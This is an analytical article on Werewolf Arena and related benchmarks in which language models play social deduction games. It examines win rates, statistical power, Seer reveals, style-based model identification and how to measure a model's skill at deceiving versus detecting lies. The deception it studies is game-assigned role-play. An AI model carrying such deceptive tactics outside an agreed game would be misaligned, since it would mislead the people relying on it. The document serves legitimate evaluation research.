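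Braverman and colleagues found that in large games, knowing who is innocent matters more than knowing who is Mafia. A detective usually dies before finding all the Mafia members, but the players it has cleared can keep working together. In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective sends these players an encrypted list of their names, then asks the village to vote the detective out. The game then reveals the detective's role, so the cleared players know they can trust the list.

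The effect grows with the size of the game. In Braverman and colleagues' simulations without a detective, the two sides have equal chances when the number of Mafia members is about 0.64 times the square root of the number of players, or roughly 64 in a town of 10,000. With even one detective, the Mafia needs to be a fixed fraction of the town to keep a comparable chance of winning. These results describe very large games and do not carry over to a game with eight players.

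The strategy would not work in Werewolf Arena anyway, because the Seer has no private channel to the players it has cleared and the moderator does not reveal the role of anyone who leaves. The Seer's death would not confirm its claims, so it has to persuade the others while it is alive.

For a game with one Mafia member and one detective, Brand worked out how the detective could guide the village without revealing its identity. The players use cryptography to publish messages anonymously. The detective's message contains a hidden list of players to exile in order, which the players uncover one name at a time. A digital signature lets them recognise later messages from the same sender.

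A lone Mafia member gains little by posing as the detective. The village then knows that everyone except the two players claiming the role is honest, and with five or more players it can remove both in time to win. Two Mafia members can do better, since one can pose as the detective while the other poses as an ordinary villager. Brand leaves the optimal strategy for that case as an open problem. Werewolf Arena has two Werewolves, so even a simplified version with a Seer and no Doctor has no known optimal win rate to compare the models with.

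## The matches between Gemini and GPT models

Bailis and colleagues had no known best win rate to compare the six Gemini and GPT models with, so they measured the models against one another in a tournament.

### The tournament

Each Gemini model first played ten games against each of the other two Gemini models, and the GPT models did the same among themselves. In each pairing, one model played the Village team and the other the Werewolf team for five games, and then they swapped. Each model also played five games against itself. Finally, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 played ten games against each other, with each model again playing both teams.

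| Stage | Pairings | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models against each other | 3 pairs, 10 games each | 30 |
| GPT models against each other | 3 pairs, 10 games each | 30 |
| Self-play | 6 models, 5 games each | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro against GPT-4 | 1 pair, 10 games | 10 |

Swapping roles keeps any advantage the game gives one team from deciding a match. Suppose the Village team wins a share *v* of the games between equally good models. A model that plays five games on each side will win, on average, 5*v* + 5(1 − *v*) = 5 games out of ten, whatever *v* is. The advantage cancels only over all ten games. If a model wins four of its five games on the Village team, it may be good at that role, or the game may favour the Village team.

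Only one of the nine possible pairings between the three Gemini and three GPT models was played. The matches that were played are a poor guide to how GPT-4o would have done against Gemini 1.5 Flash, because in a game with two such different roles, model A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed GPT-4. The paper gives the win rates only in a chart. In their conclusion, the researchers say the differences between the model families highlight the effect of "communication style and strategic decision-making" on success.

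That order has since changed at least twice. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in the Werewolf benchmark run by the French startup Foaster, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 63.3%. Foaster placed GPT-5 alone at the top and all the other models in a second group. In February 2026, Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places for Werewolf on Google's Game Arena. These contests use different rules, so the changes may not be due to the models alone.

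### What five or ten games can show

Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that ten games per pair may be too few for statistically robust results. The table shows the uncertainty in a win rate based on the five games a model played in one role. Each interval, calculated with the standard exact method, contains the true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

| Wins in five games | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
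|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

If two sides are equally likely to win each game, one of them will win all five 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. Researchers usually ask for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so even five wins out of five would not meet that standard.

If the last match had five games each way, the tournament had twenty sets of five games, fourteen in cross-play and six in self-play. Even if every set had been an even contest, there would have been a 72% chance of at least one sweep.

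In a ten-game match, a model needs nine wins to meet the usual standard for statistical significance, because if the two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least eight games about 11% of the time. But a model that wins 80% of its games against an opponent in the long run will reach nine wins in only 38% of such matches. Ten games could therefore easily miss a large difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, and were unlikely to detect a small one.

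The usual formula gives the number of games needed to tell a 60% win rate from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 190

Detecting a true win rate of 70% would take about 47 games, and 80% about 20. The framework makes many model requests per game. On a first day with seven survivors, it may request 56 bids, 8 statements, 56 synthetic votes and 7 real votes. Across 190 games, that is about 24,000 requests before the second night.

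The self-play results have the same problem. "Werewolf Arena" calls a model's self-play balanced when each team won 40–60% of the games. In five games, that means the Village team won two or three. If the Village team's true win rate is *p*, the chance of this is 10*p*²(1 − *p*)².

| True win rate of the stronger side | Chance that five games look "balanced" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 58% |
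| 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 8% |

A game that one side wins 73% of the time would look balanced in about 40% of five-game samples. The 2024 label doesn't conflict with the Village team's 70.75% win rate in Fauchard and colleagues' later games, because at that rate five games would look balanced 43% of the time.

Foaster's result is better supported. A win rate of 96.7% requires at least 30 games. If GPT-5 won 29 of 30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 19 of 30, the 95% intervals would be 83–100% and 44–80%, which do not overlap. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, though it would still apply only to Foaster's rules and pool of opponents.

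### Who got the turns

Bailis and colleagues also counted how many turns the players took per debate when Gemini 1.5 Pro met GPT-4.

| Match | Werewolf team's turns | Village team's turns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as Werewolves, Gemini as the Village team | 3.13 | 4.86 | 7.99 |
| Gemini as Werewolves, GPT-4 as the Village team | 1.75 | 6.25 | 8.00 |

The paper compares the models once as Werewolves, where GPT-4 took 3.13 turns and Gemini 1.75, and once on the Village team, where GPT-4 took 6.25 and Gemini 4.86. That sounds like two pieces of evidence that GPT-4 talks more. But each row adds up to the eight-turn cap, apart from rounding. The figures must be totals for whole teams, and any turn that one team takes is a turn the other team loses. The gap on the Village team is therefore

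(8 − 1.75) − (8 − 3.13) = 3.13 − 1.75 = 1.38,

which is the gap between the Werewolf teams again. The two comparisons are one fact stated twice.

On the first day, two of the seven survivors are usually Werewolves, so an equal share of the eight speaking turns would give the pair 8 × 2/7, or about 2.29 turns. GPT-4's Werewolves spoke more often than that, and Gemini's spoke less often. GPT-4's higher bids as a Werewolf would produce a gap like this.

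However, an equal share depends on who is still in the game. On the second day, two Werewolves facing three other players would together get 3.2 turns, while a single Werewolf facing four would get 1.6. These shares are close to the averages of 3.13 and 1.75, so some of the gap could reflect how many Werewolves were alive rather than how talkative they were. The averages don't separate the days, and they come from few debates. If nobody is saved at night and every day ends in an exile, a game has two or three debates, so five games have ten to fifteen.

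The bidding rule tends to give accused players the next turn, so a Werewolf team under suspicion will probably speak more. GPT-4's Werewolves may therefore have talked a lot because other players were already accusing them. The turn counts are also consistent with the reverse, that talking a lot made them look suspicious.

### Why GPT-4 might have looked suspicious

GPT-4 was also wordier than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which spoke more plainly. As an invented example, a Gemini player might say, "Dan changed his story. I'm voting for Dan." A GPT-4 player might say that it had listened carefully to everyone and wanted to be fair to all perspectives, but that Dan's account perhaps deserved a closer look. Bailis and colleagues attribute Gemini's success partly to this difference, because the other players found GPT-4's wordiness suspicious.

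That guess is reasonable, since long, careful speech can sound evasive, particularly when everyone knows that somebody is lying. But it is hard to test, because one model played the entire Village team and the other played both Werewolves, so GPT-4's style appeared on only one team. If the Werewolves, Dan and Paul, are wordy and the other five players are brief, a villager can identify them both from style alone.

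A villager could identify the Werewolves without knowing that two different models were playing, by noticing that two players sounded unlike the other five, and perhaps unlike the villager's own earlier statements, which are in the dialogue. The Werewolves are always the minority on the first day, so the smaller group must be theirs.

If the Village team could read such a clue perfectly, it would win every game in two days, even if the Seer died at once and the Doctor never saved anyone. After the first night, five village players would face two Werewolves, and all five would vote to exile the same one. After the second night, at least four would remain, and they would exile the other.

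The researchers do say that players noticed the difference in style. This supports their explanation, but it supports the idea of a giveaway just as well. The explanations make different predictions, though, about the two halves of the match:

| What players react to | GPT-4 as Werewolves | Gemini as Werewolves | Over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness, whoever is speaking | Werewolves are easier to catch | GPT-4's villagers suspect one another | Gemini ahead |
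| Any style that stands out | Werewolves are easier to catch | Werewolves are easier to catch | About even |
| A style that stands out, but only Gemini notices it | Werewolves are easier to catch | No effect | Gemini ahead |

If players suspected whoever stood out, both Village teams would benefit and the advantage would largely cancel out over the ten games. A giveaway can explain Gemini's lead only if Gemini was better at noticing it or quicker to act on it. But it could easily have distorted the win rates for the separate roles, which researchers would use to judge how well a model deceives others or detects deception. Five games in each role are too few to distinguish these cases.

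### Whether models can recognise a style

Text from GPT and Gemini models does contain clues to which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 responses from each of several models. It told GPT-4o from Gemini 1.5 Pro 98.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro played in the final match, but its opponent was GPT-4, not GPT-4o.

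Response length only partly explained how the classifier could identify the models. When the same researchers asked four smaller open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier still identified the right model 93% of the time, compared with 96.3% without that instruction. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that much of a model's style lies in its choice of words.

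A Werewolf player has far less information than this classifier, because the player isn't trained for the task and sees eight statements in a day. When Sun and colleagues cut the training material to ten samples, accuracy on the four open models fell to 40.3%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

Studies that asked language models who wrote a text had mixed results in 2025. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a text and a list of the ten possible authors. The models chose correctly 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models tended to associate good writing with these well-known names.

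Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*. Their models chose among model families rather than individual models, and recognised their own family best. They were mostly poor at recognising other families but did moderately well with GPT, which they identified largely by its language and reasoning. They were also more accurate on models released before their own training data ended (33.8%) than on later ones (14.9%).

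This finding somewhat supports the idea that only Gemini detected the difference. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about a year before Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Gemini's training data could have included plenty of text by GPT models. GPT-4 had less opportunity to learn Gemini's style. However, Choi and colleagues did not test Gemini, and nobody asked the players in the 2024 match to identify one another.

By late 2026, the best models were much better at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, given a single text and no list of candidates, named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time. A turn in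 a debate is much shorter than a news article, but a village player can compare several turns and doesn't need to name a company. Style is therefore probably a bigger problem for a tournament between today's models than it was in 2024.

### Length as a clue

Wordiness is also the kind of clue that models tend to rely on. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Barkhordar and Thapa showed models two computer programs that solved the same problem and asked which one they had written. Each model's accuracy was correlated with how often its own program was the longer one (0.93). Most models chose the longer program, so those that wrote long programs seemed to recognise themselves and those that wrote short ones did worse than chance.

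Some models in that study could tell two styles apart but attached the wrong name to each, which counts as a failure in a recognition test. The mistake would hardly matter in Werewolf, because a villager who correctly sorts the players into a group of five and a group of two has found the Werewolves, even if it is wrong about who made the models.

Judgements of quality can also be confused with a model's recognition of its own writing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) compared texts of similar quality to separate the two, and some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, still identified their own text well. The study had few such pairs, so its ranking of the models is uncertain. But if a model mistakes good writing for its own, a villager might trust an eloquent Werewolf, and an unusual style would then help the Werewolf.

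A model may also react to its own style without being able to identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of a model's output, meaning how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy was lower after text the model had written itself than after text by other models, even when the researchers told all the models to speak as a pirate or as a scientist. So if every Werewolf player had the same instructions, the two models might still react differently to their own style than to each other's. But lower entropy means only that a model is more certain about what to write next, not that it trusts the speaker.

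The best evidence against the idea that players spot another model simply by its style comes from Chameleon, another deception game. Every player but one knows a secret word, and the one who doesn't, the chameleon, has to blend in while the others give hints about the word. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) placed GPT-5 as the chameleon among players that were all another model. Those players identified GPT-5 less often than they identified a chameleon of their own model.

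GPT-5's skill at blending in evidently outweighed any clue in its style. Its style may still have contained a clue, though hints about a word probably leave less room for style than speeches in a debate. GPT-4 may also have been worse at adapting to the players around it. But the result shows that a model playing among unfamiliar players does not always give itself away.

### Separating style from team

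Games in which GPT-4 plays every role offer a first check on the researchers' explanation, because all the players are wordy and none stands out. If GPT-4's Werewolves did about as well against GPT-4 villagers as against Gemini villagers, a clash of styles could not have hurt them much. If they did much worse against Gemini, the clash might be the reason, but Gemini might also be better at catching Werewolves. With five games on each side of the comparison, only a very large difference would be detectable.

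Researchers could also make the models sound more alike by rewriting every statement in a common style. This would not remove all the differences, since Sun and colleagues' classifier was still right over 90% of the time after another model had rephrased the texts, but the players might no longer notice those that remained. When Barkhordar and Thapa stripped comments and local names from the programs, ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance, even though a trained classifier could still separate most pairs. In Werewolf, however, wording is part of persuasion, so rewriting it would change the skill the game is supposed to test.

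A better option is to assign the two models to seats at random, regardless of team. A player's wordiness would then give villagers no clue to whether it was a Werewolf. If players still exiled innocent GPT-4 players more often than innocent Gemini players, that would be good evidence that GPT-4's way of speaking looked suspicious in itself. Mixed teams would make it harder to credit a win to either model, so researchers would have to compare how individual players fared, over many more than ten games.

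## What happened when the Seer told the truth

Bailis and colleagues looked at the Seer separately because a win rate reflects everything a team does and can't show how well one role was played. The Seer is the only Village player who can know for certain that someone is a Werewolf, but this knowledge helps the team only if the Seer shares it and the others believe it.

### Speaking now or waiting

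Suppose again that Hayley, the Seer, knows after the first night that Dan is a Werewolf. Accusing him may get him exiled, but it makes her a target that night. If he claims to be the real Seer, the village may exile her instead.

Waiting is risky too. If Hayley says nothing and nobody leaves that day, a Werewolf who picks a victim at random will choose her one time in five. What she knows about Dan is then lost unless the Doctor protects her.

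If the Seer has already accused Dan, killing her at night has a drawback for the Werewolves. They kill only members of the Village team, so her death shows that she wasn't a Werewolf, even though the moderator doesn't announce her role. An exile doesn't show this, so the Werewolves would rather have the village vote her out.

A rough calculation shows how much trust Hayley needs. Assume that the village exiles either Dan or Hayley on the first day, that the Werewolves kill her that night if she survives the vote, that the Doctor never saves anyone, and that the village exiles someone at random on every later day. The Village team then wins 7/15 of games if Dan leaves first and 2/15 if Hayley does. If she never speaks and every exile is random, it wins 8/35. With *q* as the chance that the village believes her, speaking is better when

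7/15 × q + 2/15 × (1 − q) > 8/35, or q > 2/7.

That threshold is about 29%, which is also the chance that a random exile on the first day removes a Werewolf. So Hayley should speak unless her teammates would do worse than exiling someone at random. The real threshold is higher, because a Seer who stays quiet today can still speak tomorrow, perhaps with a second result.

Some agents in other Werewolf programs have been cautious. In *MultiAgentBench* (2025), a test of how agents cooperate and compete, a Seer considers running for sheriff and reasons that the extra influence would make it a target for the Werewolves. In a game transcript from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), one player asks the Seer and the Doctor to stay hidden unless they have a very strong reason to come forward.

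### Finding and counting the reveals

To find out what Seers did in the 2024 tournament, the researchers gave the game logs to Gemini 1.5 Pro with a set prompt. The model looked for every instance in which a Seer publicly revealed its own role or another player's. Each revealed player counted once per round, so a Seer could not raise its total by repeating itself. Bailis and colleagues then calculated five measures:

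- **Reveals per game:** the average number of reveals by the Seer.
- **First reveal round:** the average round in which a Seer first revealed its identity.
- **Unmasked Wolf:** the percentage of reveals that correctly named a Werewolf.
- **Believed:** the percentage of these Werewolf reveals that led the village to exile the Werewolf.
- **Backfired:** the percentage of Werewolf reveals that led the village to exile the Seer instead.

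Gemini 1.5 Pro also competed in the tournament, and the paper doesn't report that any humans checked its labels. Some statements are ambiguous, such as a Seer saying it has "good reason to trust Sam", which could be a reveal or an ordinary opinion. The labels mainly affect which statements are counted, because the game's records show who was a Werewolf and who left.

| Model | Reveals per game | First reveal round | Unmasked Wolf | Believed | Backfired |
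|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.67 | 61.1% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.25 | 0.11 | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.33 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.43 | 1.33 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.30 | 0.00 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-3.5's Seers always revealed their role in the first round, while GPT-4's waited until the third on average. This counts the paper's round 0 as the first round, as GPT-3.5's printed average of 0.00 implies.

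These models are dated, and by February 2026, as Kelly reported, newer Gemini models led Google's own Werewolf leaderboard.

### The counts behind the percentages

The paper gives only percentages for these measures, so the counts in the table below are inferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro made one reveal per game and played at most 20 games as the Village team. The only fraction with a denominator of 20 or less that rounds to 61.1% is 11/18, and 54.5% of 11 is 6. The other rows were inferred in the same way.

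| Model | Games | Reveals | Werewolf reveals | Believed | Backfired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | 3, 6, 9 or 12 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The tournament schedule gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 20 games each as the Village team and the other models 15 each. Without GPT-4, whose count is uncertain, the schedule totals 80 games, but the inferred counts add up to only 67. Perhaps the researchers left out games in which the Seer died on the first night, before it could say anything. With random attacks and random protection, this would happen in 14.6% of games, leaving about 68, which is close to 67 but doesn't prove the explanation.

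With so few reveals, most of the differences between the models could be chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.0% for "believed" comes from a single Werewolf reveal, so if Gemini 1.5 Pro had overlooked one successful reveal in the logs, the correct figure would be 50%. If GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were equally convincing, a gap as large as 10 in 11 against 6 in 11 would still appear about 15% of the time. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large only about 1% of the time. But six models make fifteen pairs, so a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance somewhere among them than in any one pair.

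The paper's text and its table disagree in two places. According to the text, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the highest "believed" percentages, but in the table Gemini 1.0 Pro comes second with 75.0%, ahead of GPT-4 with 66.7%. These percentages may represent as few as three believed reveals out of four for Gemini 1.0 Pro and two out of three for GPT-4.

The other disagreement concerns "backfired". The paper defines this as a share of Werewolf reveals, but the printed figures fit a share of all reveals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 5.6% is 1 of 18 reveals, whereas 1 of its 11 Werewolf reveals would be 9.1%. The choice of denominator also changes the order of the models. The text describes reveals as backfiring most for Gemini 1.5 Flash and somewhat less for GPT-3.5, but the table has 14.3% for Flash and 23.1% for GPT-3.5. Dividing by Werewolf reveals would give 100% (1 of 1) and 60% (3 of 5), which matches the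 text.

### Whether waiting helped

Bailis and colleagues suggest that the village believed GPT-4's and GPT-4o's Seers because they timed their reveals well. Gemini 1.0 Pro's results count against this, since its Seers nearly always came forward in the first round and the village still acted on three of their four Werewolf reveals. GPT-3.5's Seers came forward just as early but succeeded once in five attempts, a difference that timing alone doesn't explain.

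A Seer who waits has more to reveal. One random investigation finds a Werewolf 2/7 of the time, or 29%. Three investigations of different players find at least one 71% of the time, if nobody has left the game. The "Unmasked Wolf" figures are close to these, at 26.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the measure counts reveals rather than Seers, but a high figure may come more from waiting than from clever investigation. A low figure isn't a sign of mistakes either, because a Seer who truthfully clears an innocent player makes a reveal that names no Werewolf.

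The later rounds also include only the Seers who survived that long. A Seer who waits and dies before revealing its role lowers the number of reveals per game but doesn't count as a failure under "believed", so that measure leaves out the main risk of waiting.

The number of teammates a Seer has to convince also changes during the game. With seven players alive, Hayley needs three of her four teammates to vote with her. If each teammate independently has a 60% chance of believing her, she succeeds 48% of the time. With five players left, two of them Werewolves, she needs both of her teammates, and her chance falls to 36%. With three players left, she needs only one, and it rises to 60%. Two equally persuasive models could therefore get different "believed" scores if their Seers spoke on different days.

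In a game with a single day, a Seer has no reason to delay revealing what it knows. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a four-player version called Mini-Mafia, in which the detective, their equivalent of the Seer, always learns who the mafioso is. The best detective, GPT-5 Mini, announced the mafioso's identity in the first round of discussion 99.8% of the time. In one longer game, a detective played by DeepSeek V3.1 withheld this information until the others challenged it. The mafioso asked why the detective hadn't shared that result first, the villager agreed, and they voted the detective out. Costa and Vicente blame the delay for the loss of trust, though a single game shows only that a late reveal can arouse suspicion.

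### A persuasive Seer or a credulous village

In the 2024 games, one model played the whole Village team, so when GPT-4o's Seers were believed ten times out of eleven, their teammates were also GPT-4o. That rate doesn't separate how well the Seers argued from how readily the other players trusted anyone who claimed to be the Seer.

A game in Foaster's benchmark has the same ambiguity. A Seer played by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS correctly accused a Werewolf played by Grok 4. Grok 4 replied that it was the real Seer and that its accuser was the Werewolf. The one remaining villager, also played by GPT-OSS, sided with Grok 4, and the village voted out the Seer. Foaster attributes this to Grok 4's bluff, but a better speech from the Seer or a more careful villager might have prevented it.

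Players can also reject a true reveal because of how the Seer delivers it. In another of Foaster's games, the Seer accused the newly elected mayor, who called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village exiled the Seer. In a nine-player game in *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), the village voted out the real Seer by six votes to three and kept a Werewolf who had made a rival claim. Another Werewolf, played by a human, had argued that the Seer's statement was too brief for someone with real information.

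Costa and Vicente's experiment separates the speaker from the listener. After the night, a mafioso, a detective and one villager remain, and a different model can play each role. The researchers describe the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, with the formula

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. In the formula, *m* measures how well the mafioso deceives, *d* how well the detective discloses what it knows, and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference between *m* and *d*. If *v* is 0, the villager does no better than chance, so even an excellent detective wins only half its games. The formula predicted results the researchers had left out of the fitting much better than a constant guess of 50%, but it was less accurate when the mafioso had a large advantage.

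When a model plays both detective and villager against a given mafioso, the games yield only one win rate, which depends on two unknown abilities, *d* and *v*. The 2024 "believed" figures have the same problem. A low figure could come from weakness in either ability, and more games of the same kind would measure the combined effect more precisely without separating the two.

The villager's model can have a large effect on how often the town wins. Costa and Vicente ran 100 games with each villager model, keeping GPT-5 Mini as both detective and mafioso. The town won 65 games when the villager was also GPT-5 Mini and 98 when it was Grok 3 Mini. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective in the study, but a test with single-model teams would have made it look mediocre. The detective's model also matters. With Grok 3 Mini as both villager and mafioso, the town won between 28 and 98 games depending on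 the detective. It won the fewest with Llama 3.1 8B, which often didn't mention that it was the detective.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that some of the most persuasive models it tested, such as Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. A village of players all running such a model would get a high "believed" score both because its Seer is persuasive and because its other villagers are easy to persuade. GPT-5 Mini's results show that the two traits don't go together in every model, so researchers can't correct every model's score with the same adjustment.

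A mixed-team design for Werewolf Arena would keep the Werewolves and the ordinary villagers on fixed models and have each of the six models play the Seer in turn. Differences in how much the villagers believed the Seer would then reflect how persuasive each Seer was. Keeping the Seer fixed and changing the villagers' model would show how the models differ as listeners. Six models give 36 combinations of Seer and villagers, and the 2024 tournament covered only the six in which both were the same model.

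Changing several roles at once would not isolate the Seer's effect. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed models within teams in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*. The village's win rate ranged from 55% to 90% across six arrangements of 20 games each, but the arrangements also changed which models played the Werewolves, so the gap can't be attributed to the Seer.

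A test of the listeners' judgment would also have to include false claims. A village that believes every self-declared Seer would score 100% on true reveals, but it would also believe a Werewolf who claimed to be the Seer. If one village believes 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and another believes 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the second is much better at telling them apart, but the first would score higher on the 2024 measure.

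Researchers could test the listeners with less computation by replaying old debates. They could stop a game just after a reveal, show the same transcript to villagers played by different models, and ask each how it would vote. Measuring the speaker would still take full games, because a replay wouldn't show how a Seer handles follow-up questions.

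## What the results say about deceiving and about detecting

The Seer's results don't separate speaking convincingly from listening well, and a win rate for the whole game has the same problem. If a Werewolf team wins 70% of its games against a Village team, its players may be good at lying, or its opponents may be poor at catching lies.

### Two models, four pairings

To separate skill at deceiving from skill at detecting, researchers have to change the model on one team while keeping the other team the same. For example, two invented models, Ash and Birch, can each play either team, which gives two self-play pairings and two cross-play pairings. The table shows invented win rates for the Village team.

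| | Ash as Werewolves | Birch as Werewolves | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ash as the Village team** | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| **Birch as the Village team** | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| **Column average** | 70% | 60% | |

The rows compare the models as detectors. Ash's villages win 20 percentage points more often than Birch's against the same two sets of Werewolves. The columns compare the models as deceivers, and Ash is worse, since villages beat its Werewolves 70% of the time and Birch's 60%.

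A match between Ash and Birch would hide this. Ash would win 70% of its games as the Village team and 40% as the Werewolves, or 55% overall, and would look like a slightly better all-round player. Let *D* be Ash's lead in detecting and *L* its lead in deceiving, both in percentage points. The two cross-play cells differ by *D* + *L*, and the two self-play cells by *D* − *L*:

D + L = 70 − 60 = 10

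D − L = 80 − 50 = 30

The solution is *D* = 20 and *L* = −10. A match with swapped roles measures only the sum of the two leads, so researchers comparing just two models also need the self-play games.

"Detecting" and "deceiving" are shorthand here, because the rows and columns measure everything a model does for its team. A Village team also has to agree on a target, and Werewolves also have to choose their victims well at night.

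Now suppose Ash and Birch write so differently that villagers can often tell them apart, and that this adds 10 points to the Village team's win rate whenever the teams run on different models.

| | Ash as Werewolves | Birch as Werewolves | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ash as the Village team** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Birch as the Village team** | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| **Column average** | 75% | 65% | |

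Both cross-play cells rise, but every row and column contains one of them, so the rows still differ by 20 points and the columns by 10. The giveaway shows up separately, as the gap between the cross-play average (75%) and the self-play average (65%). However, a researcher who tested both villages only against Birch's Werewolves would measure Ash's lead in detecting as 30 points, and one who used only Ash's Werewolves would measure it as 10.

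A gap between cross-play and self-play could have a cause other than style. Villages would also do worse in self-play if models tended to trust text that resembles their own. Simple addition also fails for win rates near 0% or 100%, since a village that already wins 95% of its games can't gain 10 points. Costa and Vicente's formula for Mini-Mafia avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the odds.

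With a third model, self-play is unnecessary. If Ash's and Birch's villages both play against Cedar's Werewolves, neither village faces Werewolves that play in its own model's style, and the difference between the villages' win rates is an estimate of *D*.

### What the 2024 games can support

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 played five games in each of the four cells. Bailis and colleagues report balanced self-play for every model except GPT-3.5, so these two models' self-play cells differ by at most one win in five, or 20 points.

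Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini won seven of the ten cross-play games. Then *D* + *L* would be 40 points, and Gemini's leads in detecting and in deceiving would each lie between 10 and 30 points. That would suggest Gemini is somewhat better at both, but with five games per cell, each lead has a margin of error of about 44 points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 96 games per cell, or 384 in all.

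The researchers also write that Gemini did especially well as a Villager. If this means that it won more games on the Village team than as the Werewolves, Village teams must have won more than half of the cross-play games, while self-play was roughly even. A style giveaway would produce that pattern, although ten games against ten are too few to establish it. Bailis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4's Werewolves talked more and so gave the villagers more chances to spot them. If so, Gemini's apparent skill at detecting was partly due to GPT-4's weakness at deceiving.

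The games within each model family are more useful. Each model played 15 of them on each team. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the other two Gemini models in both roles, which is the paper's best evidence that one model was ahead at deceiving and at detecting. But the margin of error on the difference between two models in one role is about 36 percentage points. All these models are now out of date, and later studies have used newer models, much larger samples or measures other than winning.

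### Scoring each statement

*WOLF* measures deception and detection by having the speaker assess its own honesty after every public statement, while all the other players judge whether the statement was deceptive. The benchmark sorts deception into four types: omission (leaving out something important), distortion (twisting a fact), fabrication (making one up) and misdirection (drawing attention elsewhere). Its suspicion scores give recent judgements the most weight.

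The researchers ran 100 games and analysed 7,230 statements. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When players judged a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time (their precision). Their overall accuracy, which also counts the lies they missed and the honest statements they recognised, was only about 52%. Players were more precise about Werewolves and raised more false alarms about Villagers.

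These figures are hard to reconcile. If 31% of all statements were deceptive, a player who never suspected anyone would be right 69% of the time. Village players have less reason to lie than Werewolves, so the true share is probably lower and the score for never suspecting anyone even higher. An accuracy of 52% would then be worse than no detection. But a player whose suspicions are right 72% of the time must do better than that baseline, because the right suspicions correct more errors than the wrong ones add. The precision and accuracy figures therefore probably come from different sets of judgements or different ways of averaging, and neither is safe to quote alone as the rate at which models catch lies.

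The 31% measures how often Werewolves lied, not how well. A skilled Werewolf might tell the truth for most of the day and lie once, about its role, when it matters. The figure may also depend on self-reporting, which could miss omissions that a model doesn't classify as dishonest.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* labels speech by the speaker's assigned role instead of relying on self-reports. Its researchers warn that these labels do not verify the speaker's intentions. If Werewolves elsewhere are honest as often as they were in *WOLF*, many statements labelled Werewolf contain no lie.

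*Beyond Survival* (2025) instead compares models with people, treating human players' choices as the right answers. Models answer multiple-choice questions on skills such as inferring roles, reasoning about deception and arguing persuasively. A separate test compares the models' votes with the winning team's. Leading models of the time fell short. This scoring separates speech from voting, but recognising a good lie in a list is easier than inventing one during a debate, and a model can match the winners' votes for bad reasons.

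### Foaster's separate ratings

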